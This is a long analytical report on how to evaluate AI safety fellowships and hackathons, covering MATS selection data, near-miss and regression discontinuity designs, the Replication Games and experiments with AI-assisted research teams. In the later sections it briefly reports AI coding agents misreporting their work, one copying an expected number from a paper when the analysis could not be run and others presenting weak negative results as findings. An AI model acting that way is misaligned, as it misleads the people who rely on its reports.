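|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in mentor ratings explained by application features | 8% | 34% | 26% |
| Chance that an accepted applicant beat a rejected one on the coding test | 71% | 70% | 78% |
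| Correlation of coding test with mentor rating | −0.11 | −0.18 | +0.02 |
| Correlation of research-plan grade with mentor rating | +0.23 | +0.11 | +0.06 |
| Correlation of research-plan grade with having published | +0.08 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

The first row comes from MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, which uses a regression to predict each fellow's rating from features such as education, a coding test and reviewers' scores. The percentage is R², defined as:

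R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average rating)

An R² of 0 means the application predicts ratings no better than guessing the average for everyone, and an R² of 1 means it predicts them perfectly.

The website's headline is that application features explain at most about 25% of the variation, although two of the three figures are higher. The headline may still be right, because the analyst tested the regression on the same fellows used to build it, and a regression with enough features finds patterns even in noise. The lists of inputs suggest five features for cohort 7 and nine for each later cohort. Nine meaningless features would on average explain about 17% of the variation among the 55 fellows in cohort 9. Adjusted R², the standard correction for this problem, lowers the three figures to roughly 0%, 23% and 12%.

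The ratings are also noisy. A cohort has about 100 mentors for about 120 fellows, so a typical mentor rates only one or two, and a strong fellow with a strict mentor may score below an average fellow with a lenient one. The four marks also overlap, and in MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single factor accounts for 60% to 69% of their variation. This looks like a halo effect, where a mentor who thinks well of a fellow gives high marks for everything.

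### The coding test

Applicants to these cohorts took CodeSignal, a commercial coding test. Accepted applicants usually had higher scores than rejected ones, but among fellows the scores had almost no relation to mentors' ratings. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found this pattern in all three cohorts and treats it as significant evidence against using the test to score applicants. The correlations in the table are Spearman's ρ, which is 1 if two rankings of the same people are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

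Selection probably explains the paradox. Reviewers probably looked at the test scores, so most fellows had good ones, and a test can't separate people whose scores are nearly the same. Suppose the test had a correlation of 0.30 with performance among all applicants, and fellows' scores varied half as much as applicants' scores. The correlation among fellows would be about 0.16, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of 70. Applicants who got in despite poor scores must have impressed reviewers in other ways, which can push the correlation below zero. MATS therefore has good reason not to use the test to rank strong candidates, but the test might still help it reject weak ones.

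Selection also limits the evidence from MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* Anthropic and OpenAI jointly run a MATS stream and set its applicants a five-hour engineering task. Among the 87 who completed it, the correlation between MATS's overall application score and their score on the task was 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.26. All 87 had already passed several rounds of selection.

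*Yale EA's Fellowship Application Scores were not Predictive* describes a similar failure at a student fellowship. The organisers admitted most applicants in the spring rounds, so a narrow range of scores is a less convincing explanation for this failure.

### Grades for research plans

A research plan might be a better early sign, since a fellow writes it during the programme. MATS alumni graded the winter 2023–24 cohort's plans, and the median grade was 76 out of 100. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares such grades with mentors' ratings in three later cohorts and finds correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06.

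These correlations are weak. If both measures follow a bell curve and we pick two fellows at random from the same cohort, the one with the better plan also has the higher mentor rating about 58% of the time in cohort 7, 54% in cohort 8 and 52% in cohort 9, compared with 50% by chance.

The apparent decline could easily be due to chance. With 72 fellows in cohort 7, the confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.44, and with 86 in cohort 9 it runs from about −0.15 to 0.27. MATS also changed the grading rubric between cohorts. Graders using the newer rubric may be scoring a plan's potential to reduce AI risk, while mentors rate how well a fellow carries out the research. Both could be worth measuring, but in that case one score can't substitute for the other.

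Plan grades had almost no relation to whether a fellow later published. The cohort 9 result is weak evidence because its members had had only about six months to publish, and only 12 of the 87 had done so. Even if those 12 had written the 12 best plans, the correlation would have been only about 0.6. The cohort 7 result is more informative because its members had had longer. Fellows with good grades are presumably more likely to get the funded extension, which gives them more time to write papers. That should have produced some correlation even if the grades did not measure research quality.

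Applications are a somewhat better guide to publication. In the four cohorts that MATS examined, the chance that a fellow who published had a higher predicted score than one who didn't was between 72% and 78%. These are in-sample fits too, and one of them uses just 21 fellows, with a confidence interval from 56% to 97%. In the two most recent cohorts, the most useful feature was the reviewers' score for an applicant's previous publications, and people who have published before tend to publish again with or without a fellowship.

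An organiser therefore can't rely on these scores to decide in week six which project deserves an official's attention. The scores also don't measure whether a decision-maker used the work.

### Seventeen programmes without a comparison group

If scores barely distinguish between good candidates, the people who narrowly miss a place should be similar to those who narrowly get one. Programmes could learn a lot by following both groups, but hardly any have published such a comparison.

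*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audits 17 programmes, including MATS, AI Safety Camp, Apart Research, Anthropic's fellowship and ERA. Thomas-Walters is an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety and has no stake in any of the programmes. An AI system did the first search, and Thomas-Walters then checked each figure against the live page.

| What the programme did | Programmes out of 17 |
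|---|---|
| Published a comparison group of any kind | 0 |
| Set its outcome measures before a cohort began | 0 |
| Published a full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Published the response rate of its survey | 2 |
| Published caveats alongside its main figure | 2 |

MATS is one of the two programmes that report a response rate. Others publish percentages that readers can't interpret. For example, BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, says that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but it doesn't define such a role or say how many graduates it counted.

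Thomas-Walters observes that the best-funded organisations tend to share the fewest details, while AI Safety Camp, with one of the smaller budgets, paid for an outside assessment and published all of it. Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, replied that the camp had a stronger motive to do so because its fundraising was going badly. He also said that the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) had investigated MATS in detail several times without publishing the results. The zero in the audit's first row therefore counts only published comparisons. Better evidence may exist in private, but it doesn't help other funders or applicants choosing between programmes.

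Kidd doubts that an independent evaluator would necessarily do better than Coefficient Giving, because judging whether a programme reduces catastrophic risk takes expertise in AI safety strategy. That is a fair point about judging the value of research, but any careful evaluator could check whether rejected applicants found similar jobs.

In response to the audit, ML4Good, a training programme outside the 17, published its own impact assessment. According to its comment on the audit, the assessment includes a survey response rate, a full cost per outcome and caveats, and ML4Good chose its outcome measures before surveying alumni. ML4Good has no comparison group yet but aims to have one for its next cohort.

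Future Academy, a related programme that introduced people to effective altruism, surveyed its top 30 rejected applicants and heard back from 14. Ten of the 14 had done nothing similar instead, and the 14 respondents scored 40% lower than the fellows on the programme's own outcome measure. Some of that gap probably existed before the programme, because the fellows included its strongest applicants. The 16 who didn't reply may also have differed from the 14 who did.

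### When a placement adds to the field

Thomas-Walters argues that when a fellow gets a job at an AI safety organisation, the programme has added someone to the field only if the fellow would not have got there anyway and the job would not otherwise have gone to someone equally good.

The number of people added is then:

added = N × (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Suppose a programme reports 100 placements, but 40 of those fellows would have found jobs in the field without it. If someone equally good would have taken 70% of the remaining 60 jobs, the programme has added only 18 people. A placement count can therefore greatly overstate how much a programme has grown the field.

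No audited programme has published evidence on the second condition, which is harder to study because it involves asking employers. Thomas-Walters found only one organisation that comes close to doing so. The careers charity 80,000 Hours says that 15 of its headhunting cases involved a candidate whom the employer "weren't otherwise exploring". Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they make an appointment, who else was on the final list and what they would have done without the successful candidate. If strong junior researchers are as plentiful as Zurek's review suggests, managers will often say they would have hired the next person on the list.

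A placement that fails both conditions may still have helped a fellow start sooner or reduced an employer's screening work, but a placement rate doesn't measure either benefit.

### Comparing applicants on either side of the line

Thomas-Walters proposes testing the first condition with a regression discontinuity design, which suits any programme that scores its applicants and admits those above a cutoff. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff are very similar, except that only those above it were admitted. If outcomes jump at the cutoff, admission is the most likely cause.

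The basic equation is:

Y = α + τD + β(X − c) + γD(X − c) + ε

Y is the outcome, such as whether the applicant works full-time on AI safety 18 months later. X is the application score and c the cutoff. D is 1 for applicants above the cutoff and 0 for the rest. α is the expected outcome just below the cutoff, β is the slope below it, γ is the change in slope above it, and ε is everything else that affects the outcome. τ is the effect of admission, measured as the jump in the expected outcome at the cutoff.

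In an invented example, a programme admits everyone who scores at least 70 and then looks up the applicants 18 months later. The applicants fall into four groups of equal size.

| Application score | 60–65 | 65–70 | 70–75 | 75–80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted | no | no | yes | yes |
| Working in AI safety | 34% | 38% | 54% | 58% |

Comparing everyone admitted with everyone rejected gives a difference of 20 percentage points (56% against 36%). This overstates the effect, because people with higher scores do better even among the admitted and among the rejected. Comparing only the two middle groups, a near-miss comparison, reduces the difference to 16 points. The regression extends each trend to the cutoff score of 70, where the lower trend reaches 40% and the upper one starts at 52%. The estimated effect, τ, is therefore 12 points.

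*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared grant applicants just above and just below the funding line, all of whom had recently finished a PhD. Over the next eight years, those just above the line received more than twice as much research money, a gap of €180,000, partly because those just below it stopped applying for other grants.

A jump in outcomes at the admission cutoff measures the difference between being admitted and being rejected, including any harm that rejection does. A rejected applicant may conclude that AI safety isn't for them and leave the field, in which case a fellowship that taught its members nothing would still appear to help them. Rejection can also help applicants. *Early-career setback and future career impact*, a study of applicants to the US National Institutes of Health, found that the near-misses later outperformed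 the narrow winners.

The job market creates a similar problem. If a fellow takes a job that a near-miss would otherwise have got, the fellow's group gains one placement and the other group loses one. The comparison then shows a benefit even though the field has gained nobody, so the design can't replace the questions to employers.

### Finding a usable cutoff

The method needs a score cutoff that determines who gets in. In summer 2026, MATS sent roughly the top 600 applicants by overall score to its mentors, but that cutoff would be a poor choice because people just above it had almost as little chance of a place as people just below it. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that mentors on the empirical track ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who had advanced by the regular route.

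The later selection stage offers a more promising comparison group. MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 more applicants on a waiting list, and the waitlisted applicants are a natural near-miss group. Each stream ranked its own applicants, so an evaluator would have to measure how far each applicant was from that stream's cutoff.

Mentors don't always choose in order of score, and some people on a waiting list eventually get in. *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* distinguishes a sharp design, where funders mostly follow the scores, from a fuzzy one, where they make exceptions near the cutoff. In a fuzzy design, the evaluator divides the jump in outcomes by the jump in the chance of taking part:

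effect of taking part = jump in outcome / jump in participation

If 90% of people just above the line take part, compared with 15% of those just below, participation jumps by 75 points at the line. A 12-point jump in outcomes implies an effect of 16 points for those whose participation depended on the line. This correction is less reliable if mentors regularly pass over high-scoring applicants in favour of people who suit their project, because the two groups may differ in ways the scores don't measure.

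Near-misses can also apply again. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of applicants for summer 2026 had applied before. Other near-misses will have joined a different fellowship. The comparison then measures the value of getting into this programme now, relative to the applicant's next-best option. That is useful to know, but it is smaller than the value of fellowships as a whole.

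ML4Good also objected that it admits everyone who meets a fixed standard rather than filling a set number of places. The design still works in that case, because a fixed standard is also a cutoff and ML4Good agrees that its 15th and 16th candidates differ little.

### Small cohorts and exceptional people

Most programmes are too small to run this study alone. If about half of applicants end up in AI safety, comparing the 120 applicants who received offers from MATS with the 63 it waitlisted would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least about 22 percentage points, at the usual 5% significance level. Pooling four such cohorts would reduce this to about 11 points. A full regression discontinuity needs considerably more people because it also involves estimating the slopes on either side of the cutoff.

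Thomas-Walters therefore recommends combining data from several programmes, or using a plain near-miss comparison if that isn't possible. Pooling makes it harder to judge any one programme. A small study would be easy to misread. If its sample is only large enough to reveal a difference of 20 points, failing to find a difference of 5 is not evidence that the programme doesn't work.

A deeper objection is that a few exceptional people may produce most of a programme's value. ML4Good's commenter guessed that the best three participants in a group of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined. A near-miss comparison would give the organisers information about the 15th participant, but they run the programme mainly for the top three.

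Thomas-Walters replied that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make its biggest difference near the cutoff. This is plausible but unproven. Bringing an outstanding researcher's career forward by a year could easily be worth more than turning two average applicants into average researchers. Thomas-Walters accepts that the design can show whether to admit 70 people instead of 60, but not necessarily whether the programme should exist.

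The objection also depends on organisers being able to recognise exceptional people in advance. ML4Good's commenter could not recall anyone from the lowest-rated tenth of those admitted turning out to be in the top tenth. But Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior colleagues, in which the two strongest performers had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". If that is typical, there are future top performers just above and just below the cutoff.

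### Consent and missing people

Applicants gave programmes their data for admissions decisions, so using it to study their careers is a different purpose. Thomas-Walters says a programme would need either fresh consent or a documented legitimate-interests assessment, which weighs the organisation's reasons for using the data against the applicants' privacy. The programme should also replace names with codes during the analysis and report nothing about individuals.

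Asking past applicants for consent could bias the comparison. Rejected applicants who left the field have little reason to answer, so the replies would make the near-misses look more successful than they were. Future Academy, for example, received only 14 replies out of 30. An evaluator can avoid surveys by looking up jobs and publications online, if the legitimate-interests assessment supports it. For later cohorts, a consent checkbox on the application form would largely solve the problem.

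Whoever looks up the outcomes should not know which applicants got in, as one commenter on the audit recommended. Most fellows list the fellowship on their profiles, so someone else would have to remove those mentions first. The same commenter recommended publishing the outcome definitions and planned analysis before anyone sees the data. Otherwise a programme could run the study privately and release it only if the result was flattering.

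### The dispute over randomised admission

Another commenter wanted stronger evidence and proposed that MATS randomise entry among its best applicants for one round. Random assignment would make the accepted and rejected applicants comparable without any assumptions about scores or cutoffs.

Kidd opposed this because the field may have only a few years before AGI, meaning AI with human-level abilities in every area, so every cohort matters. A slightly worse set of fellows would waste the time of the best mentors, who are scarcer than good fellows. The mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and MATS cannot make them accept someone they don't want. Kidd added that MATS's most important results, such as new organisations, typically appear 6 to 18 months after the programme.

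MATS's data partly undermine the first argument. MATS describes fine-grained ranking within the top fifth of applicants as "largely guesswork", so choosing among them by lottery might do little harm. But that conclusion applies only to application data. Mentors can also use interviews and work tests, and the analysis doesn't show how well those predict performance.

A compromise would be to fill only the last places by lottery, from candidates whom mentors already consider acceptable. But if MATS filled its last 20 places this way from 40 candidates, it would need about 14 cohorts to detect a 12-point effect reliably, or more than four years at three cohorts a year. On Kidd's timeline, the result would probably come too late to be useful. A lottery for all 120 places among 240 candidates could detect the effect in three cohorts, but that is what Kidd objects to.

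Thomas-Walters replied that short timelines strengthen the case for a retrospective study, which wouldn't disturb any cohort or involve asking mentors to take fellows they don't want. The study could also start immediately, because 18 months have already passed for anyone who applied before mid-2025 and someone only has to collect their outcomes. The evidence would be weaker than a randomised trial's, but MATS could have it before choosing many more cohorts.

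Kidd suggested some alternatives, including having a panel of experts assess fellows' research at the end of the programme. This would be quicker than following their careers. But MATS already grades research plans, and those grades are only weakly related to mentors' ratings, so it would be sensible to check first whether two panels give the same work similar grades.

### Adding the use of research as an outcome

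The result of such a study can depend on which outcome the evaluator measures. Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, compared 408 UK researchers who won early-career awards with similar applicants who reached the final stage but did not win. The winners later received more research income, but overall they did not have significantly more publications or citations.

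Thomas-Walters proposes full-time work in AI safety as the main outcome and publication as a secondary one. A study with those outcomes could show that a fellowship helps people start careers in the field, but not whether anyone uses their research. To learn that, the evaluator would also have to record any documented use of each applicant's work.

Decision-makers rarely use this kind of work, so the study would have to be much larger. If 3% of fellows and 1% of near-misses produced something that a decision-maker used, an evaluator would need about 760 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. At 63 near-misses per cohort, MATS would need 12 or 13 cohorts, so only a study across many programmes could realistically reach that number.

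The search would also have to be equally thorough for both groups. Programmes publicise their fellows' successes, but nobody does the same for rejected applicants. An evaluator could avoid this imbalance by first listing the research cited in documents such as developers' safety reports and draft standards, then checking which authors had been fellows and which had narrowly missed a place.

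## Experiments and follow-up studies of similar formats in other fields

Researchers in other fields have studied similar short formats by pooling the results of many events, following up projects or assigning teams at random.

### Replication Games

The Institute for Replication, which checks published social science, holds one-day events called Replication Games. About three weeks beforehand, a small team of researchers from the same subfield gets a shortlist of around five papers and picks one with public data and code. The team reruns the analysis, tries reasonable alternatives such as different control variables, and writes a standard report. The Institute shares the report with the original authors and publishes it with any response.

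*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026) pools the first 110 papers checked. Some of the teams came from 11 Games, and the Institute's editors recruited the others. Teams reproduced the published results 85% of the time. When they changed the analysis, 72% of the originally significant estimates stayed statistically significant and kept the same direction. Teams also found coding errors in about a quarter of the papers, including at least one where the main treatment variable was mislabelled for many observations.

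A single report can't show how often published economics findings hold up. The Institute could calculate these rates because every team asked the same questions and used the same definitions. The 216 reports from Apart Research's Global South hackathon can't be combined this way because each team defined its own problem.

Teams also worked for much longer than a day, averaging 13 active days with a standard deviation of 24. Since the number of days can't be negative, a spread that wide means that a few teams worked for a very long time and most worked for less than the average. As at Apart Research and MATS, much of the work happened outside the event itself.

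How well a result held up depended on what the teams changed. Only 45% of significant estimates held up when teams measured the outcome differently, compared with 78% when they changed the main explanatory variable. Later work on subliminal learning showed that AI safety results can be just as sensitive. Ten teams that each varied one training setting might have found the limits of that effect in a few weeks instead of eleven months, because the original method was public and took little compute to rerun on small open models.

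### Experienced checkers and willing authors

Six groups of analysts independently examined what predicted the Institute's results. Their clearest finding was that teams with more coding experience found lower robustness, probably because experienced people are better at spotting weak results. The experienced teams probably didn't pick weaker papers, since the less experienced teams were more likely to choose a paper because they doubted it.

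The format is harder to copy with newcomers because participants in the Games, who include graduate students, have usually had some training in the methods they are checking. If a hackathon team new to AI safety finds a flaw in a paper, other people can verify it, but if the team finds nothing, the paper may still be wrong.

The Games also depend on authors having already shared their data and code. All 12 journals in the study require this, and most employ a data editor to enforce the rule. Across these journals, the share of papers with a replication folder rose from 59% in 2014 to about 90% in 2021–23. An AI safety team can work the same way on papers that use open models and public code, but it can rerun a developer's internal tests only if the developer provides access.

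About 95% of the original authors the Institute contacted responded, and around two-thirds of the checkers said the exchange improved their report, often because the authors clarified a variable or explained how to get data. Disagreement remained on only 23% of the papers. The equivalent in AI safety would be a reply from the company whose test a team has criticised, such as Meta for CyberSecEval.

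The format has grown quickly. The Institute had held 80 Games with more than 3,500 researchers by late 2025, and CERDI (2026), a French research centre that hosted one, puts the current rate at around fifty a year. The pooled study measures whether papers hold up, not whether a journal corrected a paper or a government reconsidered a policy because of a report, so the Games have the same gap in evidence about uptake as AI safety programmes.

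### Teams with and without AI in 2024

The Institute also used the format for a randomised experiment, reported in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026). Over seven events between February and November 2024, the experiment assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, and each team to one of three conditions. Human-only teams could not use AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked. AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT and were not allowed to read the paper, data or code themselves.

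Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for coding errors and propose two robustness checks. The organisers had already reproduced the results themselves. They had also found some errors, which were real rather than planted, and had kept them private.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
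| Average minutes, if successful | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

ChatGPT made no clear difference to whether teams could reproduce a result, but teams that used it found fewer than half as many major errors as teams without it. After adjusting for skill and other differences, Brodeur and colleagues estimate a gap of about one major error per team, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 1.7. The differences in minor errors could easily be due to chance.

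The average team across all 103 missed 85% of the known errors. The adjusted differences between the groups suggest that human-only teams, the best group, missed roughly 78%. If each human-only team had an independent 22% chance of spotting a particular error, an organiser would need seven teams on the same paper for an 80% chance that at least one caught it. Seven may be too few in practice, because different teams are likely to overlook the same subtle mistakes.

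Critiquing a published test still looks like one of the better uses of a weekend in AI safety. But these figures suggest that an organiser who wants to know whether a test is sound, and not just find some flaws, should give the same test to several teams.

### AI agents in 2026

The poor result for AI-led teams is out of date. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents the data and code from 54 papers, with no human help. Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.6) reproduced every tested result for 78% of the papers, and Codex (with GPT-5.3-Codex) for 36%. The papers differ from those in the 2024 experiment, so these figures are not strictly comparable with the 37% for AI-led teams. In both studies, though, people had already confirmed that nearly all the results could be reproduced.

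People also work faster with such agents. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a small randomised study in which five evaluators reproduced results from 20 papers, with or without an agent. The agent cut the time by more than half. The true saving is probably larger, because evaluators hit the three-hour limit before finishing in a fifth of the sessions without an agent and in none of the sessions with one.

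Neither study repeated the harder part of the 2024 experiment, searching for errors that nobody has pointed out. Ten of the tasks in Alizadeh and colleagues' study were impossible because data or code was missing. Both agents recognised all ten, but when they were also given the published paper, Claude Code's score on these tasks fell to 63%. It seems to have taken the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that the analysis could not be run. An agent checking a developer's safety claim could make the same mistake if it has the developer's report.

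Nadgir and colleagues also examined the benchmark they used, a set of 45 tasks that researchers had built carefully. They found 15 tasks with errors, such as wrong reference answers, and 20 that an agent could solve by a shortcut. These problems were hard to see until agents became good enough to run into them. Test items that hackathon participants build in a weekend, like those METR commissioned at Code Red, are unlikely to have fewer flaws, so whoever adopts them has to keep checking them as models improve.

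*Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) is an event of this kind for machine learning. It invited people to use their coding agents between 15 July and 2 August 2026 to test claims in papers from ICML, a leading conference, and to publish a log for each claim tested. An automated judge checked the logs, and the organisers also reviewed the winners' logs. The event shows that the Games' procedure can be adapted to AI research, but it does not yet seem to have produced pooled results like the Institute's.

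### What happens to hackathon projects afterwards

Software hackathons resemble Apart Research's events more than the Games do, because teams choose what to build. Researchers have followed some hackathon projects after the event.

*The 2nd Workshop on Hacking and Making at Time-Bounded Events* (2019) includes a follow-up of five teams from a hackathon inside a company. About 70% of the team members said they intended to keep working on their project. Later interviews showed that two of the five projects would continue, but without any of their original members. Other groups in the company took over both projects, which fitted products those groups already had.

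Five projects are too few to estimate a success rate, since with two successes the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. How the two projects survived is more informative. Other groups had to see the work, mostly at presentations after the event, and already need it. One participant thought a project would take another month to become usable, and a group with a related product could spare that month.

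The 70% figure shows that exit surveys can mislead. If an organiser had asked participants on Sunday evening whether they would continue, the answers would have been encouraging but would not have predicted who did the later work. Three participants did win promotions after the hackathon, although the study can't show that the event caused them.

Most AI safety hackathons lack the company's main advantage, which is having in-house teams with budgets and products that can use the results. The Cooperative AI Foundation's event came close to having it, because the foundation already had a report to write. When participants in an open hackathon work on whatever interests them, the organizers have to look afterwards for people who can use the results.

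Whether a project continues is also separate from whether anyone uses its output. *The Secret Life of Hackathon Code* (2021) found that code from larger teams was more likely to be reused in other projects, whereas an earlier study had found that larger teams' projects were less likely to continue. Both can be true, since other people can use a team's code after the team breaks up. *One-off Events?* (2022) notes that most research on what happens after hackathons had looked at continuation and paid little attention to the code itself. Reuse is the more relevant measure for AI safety, because a dataset or test item can inform a decision long after the team has moved on, while a team can keep meeting for a year without producing anything a decision-maker wants.

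### METR's randomised hackathon

In 2025 METR co-organised a hackathon in San Francisco as an experiment. According to *Man vs. Machine*, the organisers' invitation, teams formed in the morning, and at 10:30 a random draw decided which of them could use AI tools. They had until 6:30 pm to submit a project, and the winners would receive $12,500.

The Decoder's *"Man vs. Machine" hackathon split teams into human and AI-assisted* reports that more than 100 programmers took part in 37 teams. Three of the six finalists had used AI. A code review tool built with AI won, and a writing tool built without it came second.

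Six finalists are too few for the even split to show that AI made no difference. Suppose 18 teams had AI and 19 did not. If AI had no effect, the final would be split three and three about 34% of the time. If AI doubled a team's odds of reaching the final, the same split would still happen about 26% of the time.

The judges' scores for all 37 teams would be more useful. METR planned to analyse them but does not appear to have published the analysis. Even with every score, the event could reliably detect only a very large effect of nearly one standard deviation, at which the average team with AI would outscore about four in five of the teams without it. An event with 216 entries, like Apart Research's in June 2026, could detect an effect less than half as large.

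### Why a short event can help an experiment

METR had a good reason to try a hackathon. Its earlier trial found that experienced developers took 19% longer on their own tasks when they could use AI. Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the trial with newer tools, and many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. METR (2026) estimates that AI made returning developers 18% faster (confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower) and newly recruited developers 4% faster (from 15% faster to 9% slower).

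METR considers these estimates unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. Those were probably the tasks where AI would have helped most. The pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept the restriction. METR is considering remedies that include a shorter, more intense experiment, possibly with higher pay.

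A one-day event fits that description. People who would refuse to give up AI for half their work over several months may agree to do so for eight hours, especially if there is a prize. The keenest AI users can still stay at home, and a team assigned to the "no AI" condition can switch to an easier project. Since every team gets the same eight hours, the event compares the quality of their results, not their speed.

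AI safety programmes could easily adopt the random draw. It is much less contentious than the randomised admission that Ryan Kidd opposed at MATS, because everyone still gets in and only the working conditions differ. The outcome measure would suit them less well, because judges can try out a code review tool in a few minutes but can't check a research finding that quickly.

### When teams can't check what AI produces

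*We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (Sankaran and Banerjee, 2026) describes a small pilot that suggests how the checking can go wrong. Three teams of four researchers each had 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper. The participants already knew the AI tools and could use them freely, while a silent observer in each team recorded what happened to the output.

The observers logged 33 uses of AI. Teams accepted the output unchanged in one case and modified it in five, and the observers recorded no decision for the other 27. Teams may have made some of those decisions privately, or the observers may have fallen behind. But all three teams complained that they had no time to take in what the tools produced, and two admitted that they had pressed on instead of checking it. One team stopped using AI to design its experiment. Another struggled with a summary by Claude that was full of unexplained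 acronyms. All three teams said they would rather have worked through the stages together than in parallel.

The study's full title says that the AI worked and the research didn't, which is more than the evidence supports. Nobody scored the papers for quality. There was also no comparison group without AI, so the deadline alone might explain the problems. That deadline was 100 minutes, while a hackathon team has 48 hours.

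Still, the contrast with Nadgir and colleagues' experiment is suggestive. Their evaluators could compare the agent's answer with a published number, and the agent saved them a lot of time. Sankaran and Banerjee's teams had an open question and nothing to compare an answer with, as is usual at an AI safety hackathon.

During the same session, an automated system wrote a complete paper on the teams' problem without human help. Hackathon participants can also use such systems, and the number of reports an event receives will then be a poor measure of how much research took place. The judges will have to do any checking the teams skipped.

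## How to design a short programme around a decision

Most short programmes choose people, then topics, and then look for someone who can use the results. An organiser who wants the results to change decisions can work in the opposite order. No programme has tested the whole procedure below. Evidence supports some of the steps, and the others are inferred from cases where nobody could tell what a result had changed.

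### Start with someone who has to choose

An organiser should begin by finding a person who faces a choice and recording what that person would do today. If no result would change what they do, the research has zero value of information for that decision, and the organiser can look for another question before a team spends a weekend on this one. The record is also useful later. For example, Anthropic has never explained what it would have done without the jailbreak defence, which would be known if someone had recorded it in a dated note before the research.

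Suppose a developer will use LoRA to train a new model on filtered output from an older one, and will start generating the data in eight weeks. The head of training has heard of subliminal learning but plans to go ahead, trusting the filter to remove anything harmful. The organiser writes down the plan, the reason for it, the date data generation starts, and the name of whoever can change the plan.

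A policy contest run by the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, covered part of this step. According to the centre's *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy*, entrants received forecasts for five AI scenarios and a four-page template similar to what political leaders get from their advisers. Each of the 29 entries had to recommend what a particular leader should do. The intended reader was an official with 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation.

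The contest's organiser divides government decisions into eight stages, from noticing an issue to drafting a law, and thinks most AI safety work stops after the second, publicising the issue. The organiser reports much better results from going straight to written advice or a draft law, but this is one person's experience, without named examples. The contest also left the hardest part until last. The Swift Centre planned to take the best entries to decision-makers only after the judging, so an entrant could address a memo to a minister who had no decision to make.

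### Agree in advance on what would change the plan

Next, the decision-maker says which result would change the plan and by when they would need it. For example, the head of training might agree to generate the data with an unrelated base model if training a test model as planned raises the share of its answers that show a harmful trait by at least 5 percentage points.

The decision-maker should set that threshold, because researchers' own thresholds can be arbitrary. Kanke (*rTaste*, 2026) had AI agents propose small experiments and set a pass mark for each one before it ran. Four agents tested the same idea, and all three AI reviewers rated all four results as supporting it. The three experiments with a pass mark of 5 points passed, but the fourth, whose agent had chosen 8 points, failed.

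Writing the plan down also makes it harder to reinterpret a result afterwards. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents had to describe each method in a short paper, which the system froze before the agents saw any results. A human team can get the same protection by emailing a one-page plan to the decision-maker before starting work.

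The organiser can then count back from the deadline. If the developer starts generating data in week eight and a second team needs two weeks to check the result, the first team has to finish by week five. A four-month fellowship would take far too long, but a hackathon with a few weeks of follow-up could finish in time.

### Cut the question, but keep the evidence

The team can answer the developer's question within that schedule if it tests only one open model, one harmful trait and the planned LoRA settings, with the system prompt the developer will use. It doesn't need to study why the effect occurs or whether it applies to other traits.

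Cutting the amount of evidence would be a mistake. To tell a 2% rate from a 7% rate reliably, the team needs about 270 answers from each model, and it can collect them in minutes. It also needs several training runs, since any single run may be unusual.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents six days and $3,000 of model use to answer the central question of each of two unpublished papers. The agents dropped promising hypotheses after testing them on small datasets, then presented the weak negative results as real findings. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. A human team with a Sunday evening deadline could easily make the same mistakes.

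Anything that doesn't need the participants' judgement should be ready before they arrive. The Institute for Replication sends teams a shortlist of papers about three weeks ahead, and METR gave Code Red participants a standard task format. Participants can also do the reading beforehand. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) paid human experts to study the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours before testing them on AI research tasks. For the developer's question, the organiser would prepare the training data, a working script and enough GPU time for every planned run, because teams could otherwise lose half the weekend to installing software.

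### Match projects to mentors

MATS fellows typically scope their project with a mentor during the early weeks. Scoping is useful practice for someone learning to choose problems, but three weeks of it takes up 30% of a ten-week programme. If the organiser has already agreed the question with a decision-maker, most of the scoping is done by the first day, and the organiser can look for a mentor who knows that subject.

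The match between fellow and mentor probably matters a good deal. MATS attributes much of its fellows' performance to what happens after they apply, including how well they fit with their mentor. But it infers this from how poorly applications predict mentors' ratings, and those ratings are noisy.

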